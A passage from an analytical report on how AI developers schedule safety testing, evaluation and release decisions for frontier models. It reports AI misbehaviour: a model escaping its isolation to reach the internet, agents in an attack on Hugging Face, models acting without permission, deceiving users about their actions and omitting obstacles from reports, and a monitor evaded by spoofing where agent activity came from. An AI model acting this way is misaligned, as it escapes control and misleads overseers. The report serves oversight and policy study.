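The evaluators no longer have a fixed model to test. If engineers change the model three times at even intervals during a 20-day window, the evaluators get five days with each of four versions, about as long as the short windows of 2025. The developer can avoid most of this problem by freezing the model and changing only the filters around it. Earlier capability results then stay valid, and the evaluators need to repeat only their attacks on the safeguards. This doesn't work when the fault is in the model's own refusals, as it was when SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

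Parallel work also needs more people at the same time. Charnock and colleagues point out that few organisations are qualified to examine these models from the inside, and a developer can't make up for that shortage by hiring within a month.

### Automating tests and grading

In the worked schedule, automation would help most with the retest, which takes five days on the critical path. If engineers needed only two days to replay every stored attack and have a model grade the results, the decision would come on day 31.

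Automated grading is least reliable when the records are long and unusual. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had to examine roughly 1,300 records of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries. They had AI agents do much of the reading, which cost about $400,000, more than all the computing in the worked schedule. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analysis was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

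Automated tests can also pass a model that they should fail. Charnock and colleagues cite Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model with a strong tendency to seek rewards. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misbehaviour in it, although it readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A grader built from a similar model may share the blind spots of the model it grades, or even help it conceal something. OpenAI notes that an agent's performance depends partly on its scaffolding, the software around the model, so a new model tested in last year's scaffolding may look weaker than it is.

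People can check the grader by reading a random sample of the records it passed. Suppose it passes nearly all of 54,000 records, the number in OpenAI's simulation of Codex traffic. At 15 minutes each, one person would need about six and a half years to read them all, but only two weeks to read 300. If none of the 300 contains a failure, then by the rule of three there could still be up to one missed failure per 100 records, or 540 in total. A sample of 300 is therefore good enough for common faults, but the developer needs a larger sample or a different test for a fault that would matter even if it happened only once.

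### Lighter testing for small updates

Many releases are small changes to a model that the developer has already tested in full. A light schedule for these might allow two days to prepare, three for question sets and stored attacks, two for documents and two for review. That makes nine working days and about 36 staff-days, compared with 34 working days and 382 staff-days for the full schedule.

The hard part is deciding which updates qualify. Charnock and colleagues list events that should trigger a new outside review of a developer's systems, and the list also works for releases. It includes a large gain in ability, more computing per answer, new tools, changes to monitoring or to agents' permissions, a serious incident, and evidence that a safety control has failed. A new training reward should also be on the list, since one produced the GPT-4o update that flattered users. If none of these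 applies, the developer runs the short tests and compares the results with limits it set before the update existed. If any of them applies, or the update misses a limit, the developer runs the full tests.

One way this judgement can fail is that small gains add up. If the developer lets each update gain up to two points on a cyber test without a full review, and the danger threshold is nine points away, five updates of 1.9 points each will cross it without triggering a review. The developer should therefore compare each new version with the last one that had a full test, which may be several releases back.

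A short test can also be too small to show a change. Suppose the old version does something unwanted in 1% of conversations and the new one does it in 2%. Testers have less than a 20% chance of detecting the difference with 300 prompts per version, and need about 2,300 per version for an 80% chance. At $1 a trial that is cheap, but they have to do it for every behaviour they care about.

Honest people with good evidence can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A team that wants to launch soon will tend to settle such doubts in favour of the light schedule, so someone with no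 stake in the launch date should choose the schedule.

Strict entry rules add less time than they seem to. If one update in five fails the short tests and needs full testing, taking 37 days in all, the average across all updates is about 15 days. Even if half fail, the average is 23 days.

### Agreeing access in advance

The worked schedule allows two days to give outsiders access, which assumes that the contracts already exist. A first contract can take weeks. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and the main dispute was over trade secrets that also bear on risk. Settling these terms between releases keeps the negotiation out of the launch schedule, though it takes some legal work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK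 AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements of this kind with the American and British institutes.

The contract terms also determine what the public will learn. Under the excerpts OpenAI has published, testers need written approval before publishing, and everything an unreleased model produces is confidential. Payment never depends on the result. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole, but it can delay a report until after the model's launch.

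METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of remote access. It used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. The agreement allowed a quick test, but METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to assess whether the model was well behaved.

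Outsiders can also save time by reviewing a developer's method instead of repeating its work. Before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible. Outside experts spent several weeks examining that process and recommended changes, some of which OpenAI adopted. Few of the experts had the equipment to run the experiment. They could find flaws in the method, but OpenAI still made the measurements itself.

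### Placing evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices with access to its systems, staff and documents. In March 2026 METR sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing a single setting made an agent's activity appear to come from somewhere else, so the monitor ignored it. Remote testing of the model would not have found this flaw, which METR called "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

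Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that a developer and its evaluators have to make.

| Design choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; whether models behave as intended | At least all three |
| Sources of evidence | Internal systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees doing similar work |
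| Length | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| Timing | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after set events, or unannounced | Until reviews are continuous, regular ones plus reviews after set events |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreed beforehand, with the evaluator in control of its report |
| Publication | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
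| Escalation | None, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and in time government |

The length of an evaluation visit matters most for a release schedule. A fixed visit is easy to plan, but it may end before the evaluators understand the systems they are examining. METR and Redwood Research planned two days at OpenAI and needed six. A visit that lasts until the evaluators are satisfied avoids this problem, but nobody can say when it will end. Evaluators who work at the company continuously avoid both problems and don't have to learn its systems again for each model. But they may grow too friendly with their hosts, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company check their findings.

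Embedding can save time because the evaluators work during training, before the launch schedule begins. They can find a weak monitor months before it would delay a release, and they can investigate quickly when something goes wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". So far, though, the claim that embedding brings launches forward is supported only by argument. Embedding a team of six for four months would cost about $1 million at the $2,000 per person per day assumed earlier. With releases seven weeks apart, that is roughly $400,000 per release, compared with $240,000 for the 20-day external window. The developer would still need that window for tests of biology or cyber skills, which the recommended assessments don't cover.

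Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outsiders "employee-like access". Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have desks, company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff, according to NDTV. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can object publicly to redactions.

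Among Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio is reviewing only one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic will pay for evaluation work by Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

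OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and their terms differ widely.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for models that covertly work against their developers | OpenAI approves which staff they talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and a test of its monitors | Narrower than METR had proposed |
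| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's behaviour tests | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. The board's safety committee will get the full, unredacted report. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but concluded that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

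In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The criticism matters for schedules in particular because an evaluator limited to approved conversations would probably miss evidence like the staff emails about weak monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

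METR's review of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows the benefits and limits of deep access. The review began before the embedded programme and took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A leading model usually loses its lead in less time than that. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

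Even quarterly reports would be slow for this industry, since a quarter is nearly as long as two seven-week leads. To affect a particular launch, embedded evaluators need a way to reach the board before it happens.

### Staged release and GPT-6 Astra

Staged release saves time only for the first customers. In the worked schedule, the developer finishes its own tests by day 17. After fixes, a retest and a review, it could open the model to a limited group on day 27, a week before the public launch, if regulators accept a limited release before the documents are finished. The developer has to pay for vetting, closer monitoring and often a second version of the model.

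OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 but gave only a small group access to the model's strongest cyber features. This gave it two kinds of evidence. The small group's use could show how the features perform in real security work, such as whether they find important vulnerabilities and whether the model stays within the systems it has permission to access. Other customers' use could show how the general model behaves, and any attackers among them would test the restrictions.

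Neither group provides the evidence that the other does. People with approved access don't face the public restrictions and so have no reason to try to bypass them. Months of trouble-free use by them would therefore be little evidence that those restrictions hold. Claude Fable 5's suspension, for example, followed a bypass of the public version's safeguards.

Limited use is good at finding faults that are common in ordinary work. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, according to the system card, as quoted by ConductAtlas. If none of 200 partners encounters a fault, the rule of three suggests that it affects at most about 1.5% of similar customers, however many conversations each partner had. That could still be 15,000 people in a customer base of one million.

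Rare faults are harder to find in a staged release because a small group of users runs few sessions. Suppose 200 partners run 100 sessions a day each, and the model fails seriously once in a million sessions. Over 20 days the partners would see 0.4 failures on average, compared with 200 for a public product with 10 million sessions a day. Staging prevents nearly all of that harm, but the partners have only a one-in-three chance of seeing even one failure.

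Deliberate misuse is even harder to detect in a small release. If one user in 10,000 intends harm, a group of 200 has about a 2% chance of including one, and vetting lowers that chance further. Thieves are a more realistic threat, because stolen login details are among the most common ways into an organisation's systems and a leaked key can work for months, as Charnock and colleagues note. A developer can watch a few hundred accounts closely enough to have a good chance of spotting stolen access, but it can't observe how attackers adapt once a feature is public and they begin to share methods.

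For these reasons, a quiet first stage can justify widening access to similar customers, but it is a poor reason to remove restrictions. If the developer fixes the date of the second stage in advance, regardless of the first stage's results, staging limits early damage but does not inform the decision to proceed.

### Fast, safe and cheap

This table applies each method to the worked schedule of 34 working days. The savings can't be added together because several methods shorten the same tasks.

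| Method | Time | Money | Evidence given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoints | 22 days | About $350,000 more | Most outside testing is of a version nobody will buy |
| Fixes during the external window | 29 days | Up to $320,000 more | Evaluators test a changing model |
| Automated retests and grading | 31 days | Less staff time, more computing | Unfamiliar failures that the grader misses |
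| Light testing of small updates | 9 days, or about 15 on average | About a tenth of the staff cost | Anything the short tests don't measure |
| Access agreed in advance | Avoids weeks of negotiation | Some legal work | Findings that the contract keeps private |
| Embedded evaluators | None proven | About $400,000 per release | Little for the developer; the public loses redacted evidence |
| Staged release | First users on day 27, the public on day 34 | Vetting, monitoring, a second version | Little, unless a quiet first stage replaces other tests |

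A developer can release small, reversible updates quickly, safely and at low cost. To do so, it needs a recent full test of a closely related model, rules written in advance for which updates qualify, enough trials to detect a change, and monitoring that would catch a fault within days. The low cost depends on earlier spending on the tests and monitoring. The software teams in DORA's surveys that release often with few failures rely on similar preparation.

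A developer can release a new flagship model sooner and keep most of the safety by spending more on testing. Testing earlier checkpoints and adding a two-day automated retest would bring the decision forward to day 19 and raise the bill by about a third, to roughly $1.4 million. At the $50 million a week assumed earlier for delay, the three weeks saved are worth $150 million, so cost is seldom a good reason to cut testing. Skilled evaluators and time with the final version are scarcer than money, and this plan cuts that time from 20 days to five. It works only if the early checkpoint is close to the final one. If late training changes the model a great deal, the developer should go back to the full window.

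None of these methods makes a release both fast and safe when the model has a dangerous ability that existing tests can't measure, or when the developer publishes its weights. Trials with human participants still take months, and a first stage with trusted users shows little about attackers. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can keep its release date by withholding the dangerous features, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber tools, but most customers then get a less useful product. A developer can't withhold features from a model once it publishes the weights, so only delaying the release or not publishing them will protect the public.

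## Deciding whether to release, hold or withdraw a model

After testing, a developer can release the model, restrict it or hold it back, and may later have to withdraw it. The test results will influence that choice only if the developer has already decided how to use them. The developer needs written conditions, a person or body able to stop the launch, a way for staff to raise warnings, a safety case, and a plan for monitoring and withdrawal. A fixed launch date can make any of these ineffective without anyone openly breaking a rule.

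### Conditions written before the results

For each risk, the developer writes down which results allow a launch, which require more safeguards and which stop the launch. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development and deployment in the policies it compared, but each release needs narrower ones. For the agent that might delete files, the condition could read: "Launch if 300,000 test sessions contain no unauthorised deletion. If one occurs, make customers confirm every deletion and test that safeguard. If the sessions are unfinished, treat the result as a failure."

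Counting unfinished tests as passes is riskiest when time is short. Suppose a test would catch a certain fault 80% of the time, but a tight schedule leaves a 30% chance that it never finishes. If an unfinished test counts as a pass, the chance of catching the fault drops to 56%, and the summary lists no failure when the test doesn't finish.

Pressure to meet a launch date can also lead a team to loosen its safety limits. When a model narrowly fails, someone will argue that the limit was too strict, and they may be right. But nobody reexamines a limit that a model has passed, so the team corrects only the errors that would block a launch. The same bias appears when staff recheck only the records that an automated grader marked as failures, because they remove false alarms without finding any failures the grader missed.

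Repeated attempts are another loophole. A model with a 30% chance of passing a noisy test will pass 83% of the time if the team can try five slightly different checkpoints and submit the best. The conditions should fix the number of attempts, and the system card should report all of them. The developer can later prove that it set the conditions before testing if it lodged a dated copy of them with an external evaluator.

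### Someone who can stop the launch

The leading developers all have reviewers for safety decisions. OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 policies, lists internal councils at Google DeepMind that review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

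In September 2026 OpenAI also published guidelines for approving the training of new models. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve. Zvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse is not concentrated at one level of management. That seems right, because three executives who work to the same release dates are likely to make the same mistake. If each independently had a 50% chance of objecting to a bad launch, at least one would object 87.5% of the time. If all three followed a chief executive who also had a 50% chance of objecting, the figure would be 50%.

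A reviewer who has had no time to read the evidence will hold up a launch that needs signatures but let through one that goes ahead unless someone objects. A hurried company will prefer to launch unless someone objects, and will tend to hold the review meeting on the eve of the launch, when refusing means cancelling an announcement. Reviewers should meet before the company makes any public commitment.

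### A route for staff warnings

The people who run the tests are often the first to notice a problem. The two OpenAI employees who warned about weak monitoring in 2026 took their concerns to executives who could act on them but were also responsible for the schedule. It would be better to send such concerns to a body that isn't responsible for the schedule, such as a board committee, and require it to answer in writing before the launch.

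California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers, and protects staff from retaliation. OpenAI's guidelines call for dissent through "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. This invites objections early, while the company can still easily act on them.

Managers in a hurry can easily dismiss a warning because it is vague, as OpenAI did when testers said that the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. A developer can prevent this by treating a serious doubt that no test addresses as a missing test result and holding the launch until someone has investigated.

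### A safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough both to develop and to deploy, and that safety cases can also inform decisions about internal use.

A system card can list fifty test results without explaining why they justify a release. A safety case starts from the conclusion and works down to the evidence. To argue that a model won't help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, a developer might need four claims:

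- Testers drew out nearly everything the model can do.
- The tests covered the kinds of attack that matter.
- The safeguards stop those attacks.
- The released version behaves like the tested one.

All four claims must hold. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%, even though every chapter of the safety report looks strong. Listing the claims also shows the developer where another week of testing would help most.

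OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Zvi thinks OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if the company followed them in full. But he doubts they would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he worries that they rely on lists, which can cover only the dangers someone has thought of.

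A team that writes its safety case in the last week before release, after managers have set the date, will mostly look for reasons to launch. It should start writing during training and ask someone to argue against release in the same document.

### A plan for monitoring and withdrawal

Before launch, the developer also decides what would make it withdraw the model, who can order the withdrawal without calling a meeting, and what customers will use instead.

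OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company can stop a model. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, a system called Control Room can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each research project to shut itself down. But someone has to give the order, and OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, a delay that Control Room would barely have shortened. A withdrawal plan therefore needs a target for detection time too.

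Zvi would count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. This would give earlier warning. If safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100, a developer that counts only successes will record its first incident after an average of 100 attempts.

A public model also needs a fallback. A developer in a hurry may retire the old model on launch day to free its computers for the new one, leaving nothing to offer customers if it must withdraw the new model. Withdrawal becomes harder every week as customers build products on the new model, so the developer should decide early what would trigger it.

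### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Zvi, reported that the model went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken.

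Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. An invented example shows how a developer might weigh going out of scope against laziness over 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Needless stops | Unauthorised actions | Cost at $5 a stop and $500 an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 2 | $1,300 |
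| Persistent | 20 | 10 | $5,100 |

The persistent model finishes more work, but it is the better product only if an unauthorised action does less than five times as much harm as a needless stop. That may be true of a model that drafts letters but is unlikely for one that can delete files or log in to other companies' systems. Better training could reduce both faults at once, and OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for later versions.

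The decision shows that OpenAI will cancel a planned launch over test results, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if cancelling were expensive. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, so customers already had a strong model. Sam Altman told CNBC that the decision was a normal part of business and that the model would not have been good for users. Safety and sales therefore both favored cancelling, which won't be true of a model that customers love but that fails a safety test.

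Jain's statement gave no figure for the bar. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, although the model left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. A similar fault had helped stop GPT-6.1. The fault may have been milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have accepted it because other results were better. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI changed the bar.

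### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI had already slowed its training in August. Its 18 August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

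On 20 September a research model in training used a fault in the network settings to get round its isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reported. The escape came a month after the August post, so the first pause had not fixed every weakness.

OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*. Only OpenAI can judge whether it is confident, but an outsider could check a condition such as an independent team having spent five days trying and failing to reach the internet from the test environment. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Zvi quotes, objected that OpenAI seemed to treat training as something that must continue while it tried to minimise incidents. He thought OpenAI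 should first have to guarantee that it would not interfere with other people's systems. Zvi would accept some risk of damage if the damage were limited and OpenAI paid for it.

In its November post, OpenAI said that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which slowed releases but gave it more confidence in them. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released the day before the post, was longer than OpenAI's earlier average. This is consistent with a slowdown, but one gap is little evidence, and the cancelled release explains much of its length.

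### Anthropic's delay and the waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model well before release, by postponing pre-training at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

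Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time. The company also recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

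A late start makes a release safer only if the launch is also delayed. If Anthropic kept its original launch date, it would have to cut the six weeks from later stages, including safety testing.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more powerful new model to improve later models. A government agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a stronger one. The rule itself would not delay public release. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. The wait would run alongside pre-release testing, so in the worked schedule of just under seven weeks, a 60-day wait would end about two weeks after launch.

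Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed waiting period in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that slowing down could gain a year or two. The estimates depend on a speculative model, but the explanation for the small effect is convincing for any industry with such frequent releases.

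The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants in US law. Developers would also have to assess risks before training and internal use, submit to tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, and host embedded evaluators. Regulators could block models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities.

OpenAI replied the same day by proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass people. Developers would have to show that they could monitor a model before building a stronger one. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI also suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but laboratories calculate perplexity differently.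 UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

### Objections to slowing down

Some critics fear that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. Others think the danger from AI is exaggerated. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, called warnings of extinction "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, said that AI companies should manage the risks themselves.

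Amodei accepts part of the argument about China. He calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week pause would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead.

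Roger Dearnaley, who commented on that post, suggested a way to judge whether this is worth it. He supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if a careful developer gets there first and 60% if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely, but a short delay could still help. For example, a delay that raised the careful developer's chance to 85% would be worthwhile if it added less than a 20% chance of losing the race. Nobody knows these numbers, but the calculation shows how someone can support a six-week delay and oppose a full pause. Time spent protecting the weights may even preserve the lead, because a rival could erase it by stealing them.

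Doubts about Anthropic's motive for the delay are harder to settle. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pre-training begin. Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before its stock-market debut. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei's essay was published. Tech Trenches acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may not explain the rise.

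The October disclosure also supports Anthropic's account, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. A real delay could still have been a small sacrifice, for example if Anthropic had just finished one round of pre-training and needed its computers for later stages anyway. METR's staff inside Anthropic could check this if the company showed them its training plans from before the decision.

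Sacks has also accused Anthropic of trying to write rules that would hold back its competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that industries usually gain that kind of influence slowly and in private, whereas the AI debate is public. But a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public through a leak, which weakens his reply.

### Clauses that let a developer relax

A developer can set strict safety requirements and reserve the right to relax them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions for relaxing its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.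 Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

The best argument for the clause is that an attacker will use the model with the weakest safeguards, so strict safeguards elsewhere prevent little harm. This holds for deliberate misuse, provided that the less protected model is just as capable. It doesn't hold for accidents, because if two developers both run agents that can escape, the second developer's escapes add to the first's.

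The clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If a rival's filters block 90% of harmful requests, a developer that used to require 99% could lower its requirement to 95%, which would let through five times as many harmful requests, and still be more protective than its rival.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Leading models typically stay ahead for about seven weeks, so a developer could nearly always argue that its lead was too small. Anthropic's delay in November shows that it will sometimes slow down anyway, but that delay was voluntary.

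Clauses like these reflect the incentives that the race models describe. A shared rule would remove the excuse for using them. According to Zvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Until then, a developer that uses such a clause should say so before the launch, while outsiders can still object.

### What the law requires before release

| Rules | What a developer does before release | Can anyone outside stop the launch? |
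|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publishes a report by the day of release; large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators | No approval needed |
| EU AI Act | Tests the most powerful general-purpose models, including by attacking them, and reduces serious risks | No approval needed, but the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |
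| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Allows outside evaluators enough time, normally 20 business days, and reports to the AI Office | No |
| US framework (voluntary) | Gives the government up to 30 days with models that reach a classified cyber threshold | Not formally |

California relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California's law produces evidence for later rules, but a developer can comply after a very short test if it describes the test honestly.

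OpenAI covers its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies legal thresholds for the amount of computing used in training. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently, so a claim that a model poses no catastrophic risk may mean different things depending on which definition it uses.

Under the US framework, the government's 30-day review comes before a model goes to "trusted partners", the first stage of a staged release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In the worked schedule, a limited group could start using the model on day 27. If the government received a test version on day 2, the review would end on day 23 and cause no delay. If the government insisted on the repaired and retested version, the review would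 start on day 25 and the first customers would wait until day 46. The threshold for review is secret, so a developer with a strong cyber model should plan for the review by default.

The Federation criticises the framework because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, which would take more time but give developers more reason to trust the result.

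The voluntary framework has nevertheless affected launches. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer. Altman wrote in a memo that this was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model", according to Tech Brew, which also reported pressure on Meta to submit its models. A planner who treats the review as optional because the law doesn't require it could set a launch date the government won't accept.

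### Judging a schedule from a system card

Outsiders rarely see a model's launch plan, but its system card often contains clues to it. One omission from the card doesn't prove that the release was rushed, since developers have good reasons to keep some details of attacks and safeguards private. The strongest sign of a rushed release is that testers found a serious fault late and the developer launched the model without leaving time for a retest.

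Comparing several releases with their planned dates can reveal more. Suppose that in three releases out of ten, testing finds a fault that needs an extra week of work. The chance of ten on-time launches in a row is then less than 3%, so a perfect record suggests that the developer either has plenty of spare time in its schedules or isn't acting on what it finds.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
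|---|---|---|
| Which version did testers examine? | The released one, or an earlier one with a list of changes and retests | "Near-final", with no retest |
| How long did outside evaluators have? | Start and end dates, and a list of what they couldn't finish | Names of evaluators but no dates |
| When did the developer set its thresholds? | Before testing, in a dated document | A threshold that changed during testing |
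| What happened to missing or unclear results? | The developer assumed the worse result | "No evidence of" a danger that nobody tested properly |
| How rare a failure could the tests have found? | Number of independent trials and an upper limit | A percentage alone |
| How hard did testers try to bring out dangerous abilities? | Versions without refusals, good tools, scores that had stopped rising | Tests of the commercial version only |
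| What got worse since the last model? | A list, with reasons for accepting each item | Improvements only |
| Did the developer repeat the tests after fixing faults? | New attacks on the repaired version | A fix that nobody outside could check |
| Who approved the launch? | Named roles, with a summary of any dissent | "We determined that the model is safe" |
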